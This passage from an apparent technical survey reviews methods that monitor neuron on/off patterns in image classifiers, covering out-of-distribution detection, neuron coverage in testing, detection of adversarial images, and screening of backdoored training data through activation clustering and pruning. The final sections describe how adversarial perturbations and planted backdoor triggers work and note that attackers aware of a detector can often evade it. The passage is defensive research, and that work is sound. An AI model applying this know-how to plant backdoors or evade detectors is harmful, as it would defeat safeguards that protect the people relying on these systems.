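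The extra bit doubles the number of BDD variables, so a limit of 200 variables allows only 100 neurons. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that it also makes Hamming distance misleading, because the adjacent intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are not adjacent, differ in only one. Cheng does not report how much the second bit helped in practice, since the race-track result concerns robustness.

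A simpler option is to record the smallest and largest value that each neuron took in training. Together these ranges form a box, and the monitor raises a warning if any neuron's value falls outside its range. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling used boxes in *Outside the Box* (2019), with one box for each cluster of training images within a class. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes rather than more complicated shapes, partly because building, storing and checking them takes little computation and memory.

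A box catches extreme values but can miss unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons produce only the codes 10 and 01 in training. A code monitor with γ = 0 would flag 11, but a single box would accept it as long as each neuron's value stayed within its own range. Dividing the training images into clusters, each with its own box, reduces this problem because each box covers fewer combinations.

### Boxes around clusters of similar codes

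*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (BBAS) combines codes with boxes, which give a range of pre-activations for each neuron. In a fully connected network, it clusters each class's training images by the Hamming distance between their codes, then fits a box to the pre-activations in each cluster. Each box partly specifies a code. A neuron's bit must be 1 if its range is entirely above zero, and is free if the range spans zero.

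For convolutional networks, BBAS replaces each channel's bits with the fraction of positions at which the channel is on, and clusters images by these fractions. Each box sets a range for each of these fractions, for each channel's lowest and highest pre-activation, and for each value in the last hidden layer. For a new image, BBAS counts how many of these quantities fall outside their ranges in each box of the predicted class, and the lowest count is the image's score. A variant adds up how far the quantities fall outside their ranges instead of counting them.

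The paper tests each type of measurement separately, which shows what the extra information is worth. "Far" OOD images are very different from the training photographs, such as digits and textures. "Near" ones are similar small photographs of other classes. The AUROC figures were:

| Quantities in the box | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of positions on | 95.8% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
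| Lowest pre-activation | 94.3% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 77.9% |
| Highest pre-activation | 93.3% | 89.7% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Last hidden layer only | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| All of these | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

For far images, the fraction of positions that were on did about as well as all the measurements together, and on CIFAR-10 it did better. On the near images of CIFAR-100, however, it trailed the last hidden layer by 7.5 points. On/off information from convolutional layers thus seems good at detecting a change in an image's general look, but poorer at detecting an unfamiliar object in a familiar kind of photograph. The second task is closer to recognising a new concept.

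BBAS did well overall. On far images for CIFAR-10, the distance variant had an FPR95 of 17.6%, compared with 24.3% for a method based on nearest neighbours in feature space. The predicted class's boxes can be misleading when the network's prediction is uncertain. Another variant therefore averages the scores for all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. On far images for ImageNet, this raised the AUROC of the violation count from 91.8% to 95.1%, still below the 96.5% of SCALE, a method that rescales the network's activations.

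The clusters do not need to come from codes. Clustering by the lowest or highest pre-activations, or by the last hidden layer, changed AUROC by less than 1.5 points in every test. For two transformer image classifiers, BBAS used the last block's output values for both the clusters and the boxes, without any on/off bits. It still outperformed every other method in the comparison on near images, with an AUROC of 82.3% on one transformer, versus 80.1% for the next best method.

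## Scoring how familiar each neuron's state is

A box treats every value within a neuron's range as equally familiar, even if few training images produced values in the middle. Neuron Activation Coverage (NAC) instead scores each neuron by how often training images put it in a similar state, then averages the scores. The idea comes from software testing, where programmers measure how much of a program their tests run. NAC is good at detecting images that look very different from the training data. But it relies on magnitudes and gradients, so its success is only weak evidence that on/off bits carry meaning.

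### Neuron coverage

Software testers track code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs. Code coverage works poorly for neural networks because almost any input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of test inputs switches on. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines a neuron as covered by a test if the neuron's sign is positive, the same condition that puts a 1 in the activation code. In the three-neuron network described at the start, an input with code 110 covers two of the three neurons, and adding an input with code 011 raises coverage to 100%.

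Testers often rescale each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 and count a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The tool searches for inputs that raise coverage and make several similar networks disagree.

DeepGauge, a later set of criteria, also accounts for magnitude. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes two of its criteria. K-multisection coverage divides the range of values a neuron took in training into k parts and measures whether the tests reach each part. Boundary coverage measures whether the tests push the neuron above and below certain bounds.

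A test set can reach high coverage without being varied or realistic. In a first layer without biases, an input and its negative together cover essentially every neuron, because each neuron is on for one of the two. This is true for both trained and random weights.

### Does coverage track faults?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed challenge to neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They altered sets of 100 images with two standard adversarial attacks, adding a term to each attack that raised coverage by spreading activity more evenly across a layer's neurons. They varied the term's weight and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets for eight networks. They counted a defect as detected whenever a network misclassified an altered image.

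Only two of 64 correlations between coverage and defect detection were strong and positive (0.75 and 0.76), both from the same network and attack, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also rarely went with more natural images (strongly supported by only one of 64 results) or a more even spread of predicted classes (by only three).

Part of this may come from the method, because the added term competes with the attack. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average without the term and 35% at its largest weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence against generating tests by maximising coverage, but weaker evidence about whether coverage is useful for comparing sets of ordinary images. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider the measure useless.

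Their data also show that the bits can leave little for further tests to add. At t = 0, the threshold closest to plain on/off bits, the original 100 images already covered 85.6% of neurons on average, and more than 95% in three of the eight networks. At t = 0.75, the same images covered only 1.2%.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found limited correlation between a network's coverage and its robustness, in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that when high-coverage testing finds faults, the more likely reason is the adversarial search that generated the tests. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided generation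 of adversarial examples with gradient descent methods. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, that study found a coverage-driven method less effective than the gradient-based ones.

One response was to drop thresholds. Neural Coverage, a 2023 criterion, instead measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this measure can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still covers everything the smaller one did.

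Counting only the tests that increase the score avoids such drops, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the tests lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. Thresholds avoid both problems because a covered neuron stays covered. This is a practical advantage of bits over magnitudes, but it doesn't show that the bits are meaningful.

### How NAC scores an input

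Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, turned coverage from a measure of a test set into a score for a single input. They reasoned that if training images rarely put a neuron in some state, an input that does so is more likely to trigger an error. Their method has four steps:

1. For each neuron, compute the state ẑ = σ(α × z × ∂K/∂z). Here z is the neuron's output, σ is the sigmoid, α sets its steepness, and K is a measure of how far the network's class probabilities are from being equal.
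2. Run training images through the network and build a histogram of each neuron's states. The height of a bar is a probability density, which is the share of images in that interval divided by the interval's width.
3. For a new input, look up the density κ at each neuron's state and compute min(κ, r)/r. The cap r means that a state needs to be only reasonably common to get the full score of 1.
4. Average the scores over the neurons in each layer and add up the layer averages. A low total suggests an OOD input.

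K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution u, which gives each of C classes probability 1/C, to the network's output probabilities p. Apart from a constant, it equals −(1/C) Σ log pᵢ. Its derivative with respect to the network's raw score for class i is pᵢ − 1/C, so the chain rule gives

z × ∂K/∂z = Σᵢ z × (∂gᵢ/∂z) × (pᵢ − 1/C),

where gᵢ is the raw score for class i. This product is positive if the neuron's output pushes the network towards its current prediction and negative if it pushes against it. It resembles the contribution score that Khakzar and colleagues used to select paths, but it keeps its sign and covers all the classes together.

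Suppose a network has two classes and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A neuron in the last hidden layer has output 2 and connects to the class scores with weights 0.3 and −0.1. The gradient is 0.3 × 0.4 + (−0.1) × (−0.4) = 0.16, so the output times the gradient is 0.32. With α = 5, the state is σ(1.6), or 0.83.

If 30 of 1,000 training images gave the neuron a state between 0.8 and 0.9, the density there is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. With r = 0.5, the neuron scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the layer's only other neuron scores 1, the layer's average is 0.8.

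Suppose another input also gives this neuron an output of 2, but the network's probabilities are reversed, at 0.1 and 0.9. The product becomes −0.32 and the state 0.17. If only four training images fell between 0.1 and 0.2, the neuron scores 0.08. The neuron's output and bit are the same for both inputs, but NAC also responds to the unusual combination in the second, where the neuron is active while the network predicts the class that the neuron counts against.

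### Results on very different images

Liu and colleagues tested NAC with OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks for OOD detection, and compared it with 21 other methods. In their convolutional networks, a "neuron" is a whole channel. On far OOD images, NAC's average AUROC was 94.60% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 86.98% for one trained on CIFAR-100. Both were the highest averages in the comparison at the time. The CIFAR-100 average hides one clear failure:

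| OOD images (trained on CIFAR-100) | NAC | K-NN | RMDS | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 93.15% | 82.36% | 79.74% | 78.37% |
| SVHN house numbers | 92.40% | 84.15% | 84.89% | 83.01% |
| Textures | 89.32% | 83.66% | 83.65% | 80.15% |
| Places365 scenes | 73.05% | 79.43% | 83.40% | 80.03% |
| Average | 86.98% | 82.40% | 82.92% | 80.39% |

K-NN here uses distances between the network's features, and RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis method. ReAct caps each neuron's output, which limits the influence of unusually strong activations.

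Digits, house numbers and textures look very different from CIFAR-100's photographs, while Places365 consists of ordinary photographs of scenes. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result on Places365 to the network, which classifies only 77.25% of CIFAR-100 images correctly and may therefore have unstable neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, because K-NN and RMDS did better with the same network, so its features evidently contained useful information that NAC did not capture.

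Comparing layers supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-100, NAC scored an AUROC of only 58.37% using the last block of layers alone, where features are most specific to classes. Adding the block before it raised AUROC to 85.25%. Most of NAC's success on this data set therefore came from earlier features, which tend to reflect an image's style more than its subject.

On ImageNet, NAC's lead came from averaging over two networks. Its average AUROC on the convolutional ResNet-50 was 95.29%, slightly below the 95.74% of ASH, a method that alters a layer's activations. ASH scored close to chance on the transformer ViT-B/16, where NAC averaged 93.2%. ReAct averaged 93.7% on ResNet-50 and 85.7% on ViT-B/16.

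NAC is also quick to set up. Building its histograms for three blocks of ResNet-50 took less than eight seconds, while preparing ViM, a competing method based on features and class scores, took about 18 minutes.

### Near images and later comparisons

For near OOD images, Liu and colleagues reported results only for CIFAR-10, where NAC's AUROC was 90.88% and K-NN's was 90.64%. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) added results for CIFAR-100. On that dataset, NAC scored 75.94%, behind K-NN at 80.18% and GEN, a score based on the output probabilities, at 81.31%.

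They also ran "full-spectrum" tests, in which the normal images include familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, such as drawings or corrupted photographs. A detector that responds to style will wrongly reject many of these. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, NAC's AUROC for near images was 49.61%, no better than guessing, though several other methods did about as badly. With all 1,000 classes, NAC averaged 76.28% over near and far images, about the same as ASH.

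Canevaro and colleagues described NAC as the best method on the CIFAR leaderboard that needs no change to the classifier. Their own detector trains a small network on the classifier's features and compares it with an untrained copy. Where training barely changed the small network, the input is probably unfamiliar. Averaged over near and far images, their detector scored 94.12% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.37% for NAC, and 83.44% on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.36% for NAC.

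The small network can detect anomalies well without its internal patterns representing the classes. When Canevaro and colleagues trained it to output a constant, AUROC on the image benchmarks rose by about 0.2 percentage points. Recording which feature values are familiar was enough, although those features still came from a trained classifier.

NAC's rank among the most recent methods is unclear. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* omits NAC from its main tables but uses the same OpenOOD networks for CIFAR. On far images, the method's best variants reached 95.15% for CIFAR-10 and 88.65% for CIFAR-100, both slightly above NAC. On near images for CIFAR-100, the best variant reached 80.26%, more than four points above NAC. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares detectors on ten ImageNet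 networks and includes ReAct but not NAC. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also omits NAC from its ImageNet comparison on a Swin transformer.

### Tuning and the amount of data

NAC has three settings per layer: the steepness α, the number of histogram intervals, and the number of training images that fill an interval. With four blocks of layers, that makes 12 settings. The chosen values of α ranged from 0.001 to 3,000. Liu and colleagues selected the settings using validation sets that included OOD images, which a user may not have. For ImageNet, those images came from OpenImage-O, which also supplied different images for one of the three test sets. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) addresses the lack of OOD images by holding out some of the training classes.

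Results conflict on how the amount of training data affects performance. Liu and colleagues found that histograms built from 1% of the CIFAR training images worked about as well as histograms built from all of them. Canevaro and colleagues found that NAC's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.09% with 1% of the images to 87.05% with all of them. The fall may occur because the number of images needed to fill an interval is fixed. If 50 images are enough whether the training set has 500 or 50,000, the larger set will give full scores even to very rare states.

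### Is an unfamiliar state a sign of error?

NAC is based on the idea that rare states trigger errors. In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on networks that predict numbers instead of classes. These networks have no class probabilities, so the researchers replaced K with the distance between the network's prediction and its average prediction. On ten data sets, they compared NAC with two standard measures of uncertainty: the disagreement among ten separately trained networks, and the variation in a network's predictions when neurons are switched off at random.

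NAC's score had the highest correlation with whether an input was OOD on six of the ten data sets. The OOD inputs were synthetic, with each feature shifted by about four standard deviations, and the researchers tuned NAC on inputs of the same kind. Among normal inputs, however, NAC's score had the lowest correlation with the size of the prediction error on seven of the ten data sets, so an unfamiliar state was a poor predictor of large errors on these inputs. Franke and colleagues see this as an advantage for OOD detection, since the score doesn't mix the two kinds of uncertainty. But the low correlation weakens the analogy with software testing, which is meant to find faults.

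### How much do the bits contribute?

NAC's state combines a neuron's output z, the gradients that connect it to the class scores, and the difference between the predicted probabilities and equal ones. Liu and colleagues tested every combination on the last block of ResNet-50, with ImageNet as the normal data:

| Included in the state | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 89.42% | 45.70% |
| Gradients to class scores | 64.13% | 84.20% |
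| Prediction difference | 80.96% | 59.39% |
| Output and gradients | 88.9% | 43.43% |
| Gradients and prediction difference | 87.85% | 49.29% |
| Output and prediction difference | 89.47% | 44.71% |
| All three | 94.57% | 26.89% |

On iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, the same change from raw outputs to the full state cut FPR95 from 35.72% to 16.58%. Adding only the gradients or only the prediction difference to the output barely helped. The combination may work because it shows whether a neuron supports the class that the network predicts. NAC builds one histogram for all classes, so an output typical of trucks would look familiar even in an image that the network labelled "cat". Monitors that store separate codes for each class handle this differently.

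None of these combinations tests the on/off bit alone. The first row uses the raw output, which includes both the bit and the magnitude.

The experiment closest to a test of binary states varied the sigmoid's steepness α on the last block of the CIFAR-10 network. AUROC rose from 85.48% at α = 1 to 93.21% at α = 100, then fell to 86.00% at α = 500 and 54.69% at α = 1,000. A steeper sigmoid pushes states towards 0 or 1, but this experiment binarised the gradient-weighted product rather than the ordinary ReLU code. The fall in AUROC therefore doesn't show that binary codes in general lose nearly all the useful information.

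The difference matters because a ReLU output is never negative, so the product's sign depends on the gradient. When a neuron is on, that sign shows whether the neuron supports or opposes the prediction. When it is off, z is 0 and the state is exactly 0.5 for any α. With a very steep sigmoid, the state is therefore close to 1 for a supporting neuron, close to 0 for an opposing one, and 0.5 for one that is off. The ordinary code records both supporting and opposing neurons as 1.

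NAC's scoring rule may also understate how useful binary states are. In Liu and colleagues' settings for this block, 50 of the 1,000 training images are enough to fill an interval. Suppose a neuron's product is positive for 90% of training images and negative for 10%. With a very steep sigmoid, both groups fill their intervals and every input with a nonzero product scores 1, so the neuron contributes almost nothing. Because NAC scores each neuron separately, it would also miss unusual combinations of common states, as a single box does.

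A large α also doesn't always produce nearly binary states. Liu and colleagues chose α = 3,000 for the last block of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the states still separated normal from OOD images well. The spread of the states depends on α multiplied by the typical size of the product. If that value is too small, the states cluster around 0.5, and if it is too large, they cluster near 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues did not include LINe, another OOD detector, among their 21 competitors, though it would have provided a more direct comparison. As they describe it, LINe finds important neurons using Shapley values (a way of dividing credit among contributors), sorts neurons into active and inactive with a threshold, and clips activations. They argue that the threshold discards valuable detail about each neuron's distribution, but they did not test that claim against LINe.

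Canevaro and colleagues provide some evidence that a graded record helps. They replaced their detector's smooth functions with histograms that recorded only whether any training image had fallen in each interval, much as k-multisection coverage does for a test set. AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 94.12% to 85.29%. However, they were comparing ways to store familiar values, and those values were not bits.

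None of these experiments includes an untrained network, which might also detect many of the digits and house numbers because they differ so much from natural photographs.

### Choosing models that generalise

Liu and colleagues also used coverage to choose between versions of a network. They supposed that a network is more robust if its training data exercise more of each neuron's range of states. To measure coverage, they calculated the area under each neuron's capped score for states from 0 to 1, then averaged the areas over the neurons. With r = 1, a neuron has an area of 1 if its states spread evenly over the whole range, and 0.1 if they spread evenly over only a tenth of it.

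They tested this measure on four collections of images from DomainBed, a benchmark in which a network trains on some styles or locations and faces another in the test. During each training run, they saved the network every 300 steps and used coverage to pick one version. The usual method picks the version with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training styles. An "oracle" that uses test images to choose shows the best possible result:

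| Network | Usual method | Coverage | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.77% | 62.47% | 64.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.34% | 68.51% | 70.65% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 61.19% | 61.73% | 63.46% |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.03% | 74.10% | 76.16% |

The gains in accuracy were between 0.17 and 1.07 percentage points, or 7% to 34% of the gap between the usual method and the oracle. Choosing by coverage sometimes gave worse results. For ResNet-50 on the VLCS collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 77.70% to 76.41%.

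Coverage ranked the saved versions somewhat better than validation accuracy did. On ViT-B/16, its average rank correlation with test accuracy (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.41, compared with 0.30 for validation accuracy. On ResNet-50, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.49. Part of coverage's correlation may reflect progress in training. As a network becomes more confident, its predicted probabilities move further from equal, which can spread the states over a wider range. Accuracy usually improves over the same period, even if the wider spread doesn't cause it to.

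In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to influence coverage directly. They trained ResNet-18 on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with an extra term that encouraged neurons to use a wider range of outputs. Average accuracy on unseen styles rose from 79.01% to 79.77%, while reversing the term lowered it to 76.60%. This is better evidence that the spread of activity affects generalisation, but it covers only one network and one collection, and the term used raw outputs instead of NAC's gradient-weighted states.

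## Do adversarial and backdoored inputs leave a distinctive pattern?

Images altered by several standard attacks switch some neurons on or off more often than clean images do, and a simple vote among those neurons can correctly classify about 90% of images as clean or altered. There is much less evidence that these on/off patterns reveal manipulation in general. Most tests used attacks that the detector had already seen, and an attacker who knows how a detector works can often evade it.

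### Why manipulation might change the code

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the small change that makes a network misclassify an adversarial image may be invisible to people, who still recognise the image's original class.

A change to an image that is too small to see can still move a neuron's pre-activation a long way. Suppose a neuron takes in all 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 colour image, with weights of equal size. If noise raises or lowers each number by 0.01 at random, the effects mostly cancel. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up, and the pre-activation moves about 388 times as far (the square root of 150,528). An attack usually follows the gradient of the network's error, not one neuron's weights, but its small changes can add up in the same way and push many pre-activations across zero.

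However, a prediction can change without any bit flipping. Suppose the three-neuron network described at the start labels an input "high" if its output exceeds 2, and "low" otherwise. The points (0.8, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.7) both have the code 111, but the first gives 1.8 and is labeled "low", while the second gives 2.2 and is labeled "high".

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, suggest why adversarial images might have unusual codes. A large network has far more regions than there are training images, so most regions are empty, and training does little to keep the neurons' outputs small there. An attack can exploit an empty region where some outputs happen to be large. To reach it, the attack has to move the image across several boundaries, and each crossing flips a bit of the code. But nearly every ordinary new image also has a code that no training image had, so landing in an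 empty region is not in itself a sign of attack.

A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants during training. The network behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, and then gives a wrong output, often one that the attacker chose. Clean data never contain the trigger, so the neurons that respond to it may be off for clean inputs.

### Finding the bits and letting them vote

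Jamil, King and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for single bits that differ between clean and adversarial images. They used ResNet-50, whose 17 ReLU layers give each image a code of about 6.3 million bits. The clean images were ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

They made one adversarial copy of each image with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which raises or lowers every input value by the same amount, here 0.01, in whichever direction increases the network's error. A second set, DAmageNet, contains 50,000 altered ImageNet images from an attack that draws the network's attention to irrelevant parts of the picture. For each attack, the researchers built a separate detector:

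1. For each neuron, compute the share of clean images that switch it on, and the share of adversarial images that do.
2. Keep the neuron if at least a fraction λ of clean images give it one value and at least a fraction λ of adversarial images give it the other.
3. For a new image, let each kept neuron vote "clean" if its bit has the value typical of clean images, and "adversarial" otherwise.
4. Call the image clean if at least half the votes are "clean".

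With λ = 0.7, for example, a neuron that is on for 80% of clean images qualifies if it is on for 20% of adversarial images, but not if it is on for 40% of them, because it is then off for only 60%.

Jamil and colleagues used 40,000 images of each kind to find the bits, 5,000 to choose λ and 5,000 for the final test:

| | FGSM | DAmageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in how often a neuron is on | about 60 points | about 40 points |
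| Highest λ tested | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| λ chosen | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Test accuracy | 89.84% | 90.81% |

No single bit separated the two groups perfectly. At λ = 0.77, only five bits qualified for FGSM, and their vote classified 83% of validation images correctly. If each bit were right 77% of the time and erred independently, the vote would be right about 92% of the time, so these five must tend to fail on the same images. Lowering λ to 0.51 added many weaker bits and raised accuracy to 91.14%. The researchers chose 0.54, which was almost as accurate with far fewer bits.

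At that setting, the detector caught 96.0% of the FGSM images in the validation set but also flagged 14.1% of the clean ones. If ten images in 10,000 were adversarial, it would catch nearly all ten and raise about 1,400 false alarms.

For FGSM, the second of the 17 layers supplied the most bits, although three other layers are just as wide. Neurons in such an early layer respond to small patches of the image, and FGSM spreads faint noise over the whole image, so the vote may detect the texture of the noise whether or not it fools the network. Noise of the same size with random signs rarely changes a prediction, so it would have been a useful comparison. Jamil and colleagues leave open whether their method detects adversarial images specifically or any out-of-distribution image.

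### Similarity graphs and a doubtful comparison

The group's follow-up, *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection* (Jamil, Liu and colleagues, 2023), first uses bits to sort images by class. It defines the similarity of two images as the fraction of bits that match in their codes. It then builds a graph in which each node is an image and each link's weight is the similarity of the two images it connects.

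If A is the matrix of similarities between images and D is the diagonal matrix of A's row sums, the graph Laplacian is L = D − A. The eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, contains one number per image. Splitting the images by the signs of these numbers tends to cut weak links and keep strong ones.

Suppose four images form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.5 between pairs. The smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian is 0, with eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1). The next is 2, with eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1), which is positive for one pair and negative for the other.

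The researchers applied this method to photographs of tench and thunder snakes, using the 1,000 bits in each layer that best distinguished the two classes in training. Accuracy on 100 validation images was 60% in the first ReLU layer, 52% in the fourth, 90% in the tenth, and 99% or 100% in the last three. They used labels to choose the bits but not to split the images. The rise in accuracy with depth agrees with the earlier findings on codes and classes.

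To detect adversarial images, they dropped the graph and trained a linear support vector machine on bits from the last ReLU layer. They tested four attacks on images from 100 random classes. With 2,048 bits, accuracy ranged from 97.0% to 99.2%, depending on the attack, compared with 90.2% to 97.7% for 2,048 real-valued features from the network's next stage. With only 1,000 bits, accuracy was still 91.7% to 97.8%.

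It would be surprising if bits worked better than magnitudes, and the paper's procedure casts doubt on that result. The researchers selected bits separately for clean and adversarial images, then combined the shortened codes into one table. A column of that table could therefore hold one neuron's bit for the clean images and a different neuron's bit for the adversarial ones. If the first neuron is on for 90% of all images and the second for 10%, that column alone would identify 90% of the images correctly, even if the adversarial images were exact copies of the clean ones. A working detector could not do this, because choosing which bits to read would require already knowing whether the image was adversarial. The 2022 detectors avoid this problem because each uses the same bits for every image.

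*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a graph Laplacian, L, to the scores a vision-language model gives for how well an image matches written prompts. The graph's nodes are prompts, and its links join prompts with similar meanings. If s is the list of an image's scores, sᵀLs adds up the squared differences in score across the links, each multiplied by the link's weight. The sum is high when an image matches one prompt well but a closely related prompt badly, which may be a sign of manipulation. The method uses real-valued scores, not on/off bits.

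### Traces of one attack or of manipulation in general?

A detector can succeed by learning patterns specific to one attack method. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning* describes a detector that uses statistics from a hidden layer to identify the type of attack, merging types that are hard to tell apart. If hidden layers carry enough information to identify the method, a detector trained on one method may miss another. The path-based detectors described earlier had the same limitation, since they were trained and tested on the same type of attack.

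SafetyNet provides the best evidence that bits can generalise. It converts the outputs of late ReLU layers into codes with either two or four levels per neuron, so one version uses plain bits and the other keeps some information about magnitude. A support vector machine then compares a new code c with stored codes cᵢ from clean and adversarial images, using the score

Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖²/2σ²) + b,

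where yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the type of image, αᵢ is a learned weight and b is a constant. For codes of zeros and ones, ‖c − cᵢ‖² is exactly the Hamming distance. Each stored code therefore has most influence on codes that differ from it in only a few bits, and σ controls how quickly that influence fades.

Lu and colleagues compared SafetyNet with an earlier detector, a small neural network that reads the continuous activations. The two were about equally good at detecting the attack used in training, but SafetyNet was better at detecting other attacks on CIFAR-10 images. Lu and colleagues believe that reducing activations to codes removes subtle but irrelevant details that would interfere with detection. That is plausible, but the two detectors also use different kinds of classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using codes.

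SafetyNet was worse at detecting DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that moves it into a neighbouring class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, DeepFool could often cause an error without producing an unusual code. The attack was much easier to detect when it had to push the original class out of the network's top five.

A further experiment suggests that SafetyNet's codes partly reflect how unfamiliar an image is, whether or not it has been manipulated. Lu and colleagues trained a network to judge whether a photograph and its depth map showed a real scene, and added two of their detectors. Inputs flagged by either detector included 83% to 90% of adversarial inputs and 13% to 19% of natural ones. They also included 82% of inputs saved as low-quality JPEGs and 57% of frames from a computer-animated film, though neither group was adversarial. Rejecting such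 inputs suited this application, but a user who took an alarm to mean an attack would often be wrong.

An attack's effect on the bits is easier to predict in networks that output a binary code, or hash. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (2023) studies networks trained to give similar images similar hashes. It argues that an attack with no chosen target leaves an image's hash about as far from every other class as a random string would be. For 64-bit hashes, that distance is about 32, and almost always between 20 and 44. A normal image's hash should be much closer to those of its own class. Most adversarial images did stand out this way, but the argument does not cover attacks that aim for a particular class.

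### Finding poisoned training images by clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses activation magnitudes instead of on/off patterns. After training, its method screens the training data for mislabelled images containing a trigger, which an attacker may have added. It records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image and groups them by label. Within each group, it compresses the activations to ten numbers per image and divides the images into two clusters with K-means.

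K-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so a further test is needed to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without a cluster, then classify the omitted images with the new network. If the new labels differed from those in the training set, the cluster was probably poisoned.

In the MNIST test, poisoned images had a small pattern in one corner and the label of the next digit, so a 0 with the pattern was labeled "1". With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Clustering activations was 100% accurate on traffic signs and on film reviews. The trigger in the reviews was a made-up signature.

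The success may come more from the wrong labels than from the trigger. A 0 labelled "1" still looks like a 0, and the network has learned to tell the two digits apart. Chen and colleagues propose this explanation, and a plot of their data shows the poisoned images close to clean images of their true class. If so, the clusters show that a group contains two kinds of digit, which is useful but is not a signature of backdoors.

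Quicker tests were less reliable than retraining. When 30% of the images labelled as warning signs were poisoned, that class split into clusters containing 29% and 71% of its images, but some clean MNIST classes also split 30% to 70%. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters are separated, was 0.09 for the warning signs both with and without poisoned images.

Later work found triggers that are harder to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images, do not separate well from clean data in a network's features. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that work on networks nobody has poisoned. Activation clustering could not distinguish image sets containing these triggers from clean sets, and some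 clean sets looked more suspicious than those with triggers.

### Neurons that only the trigger switches on

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) confirmed an earlier finding by Gu and colleagues that backdoor triggers activate neurons that are dormant on clean data. The paper calls a neuron dormant if its output is zero, which is a 0 in the activation code. To find dormant neurons, Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by average activation on clean inputs, which measures how strongly a neuron fires rather than whether it is on or off. The two measures agree at the bottom of the ranking, because a ReLU neuron's average is zero only if the neuron is off for every clean input.

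They then removed channels from the last convolutional layer, least active first, until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by about four percentage points. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for a pair of sunglasses that made a face recogniser report a chosen person, from 77% to 13% for a noise that changed how a network recognised spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for a sticky note on traffic signs.

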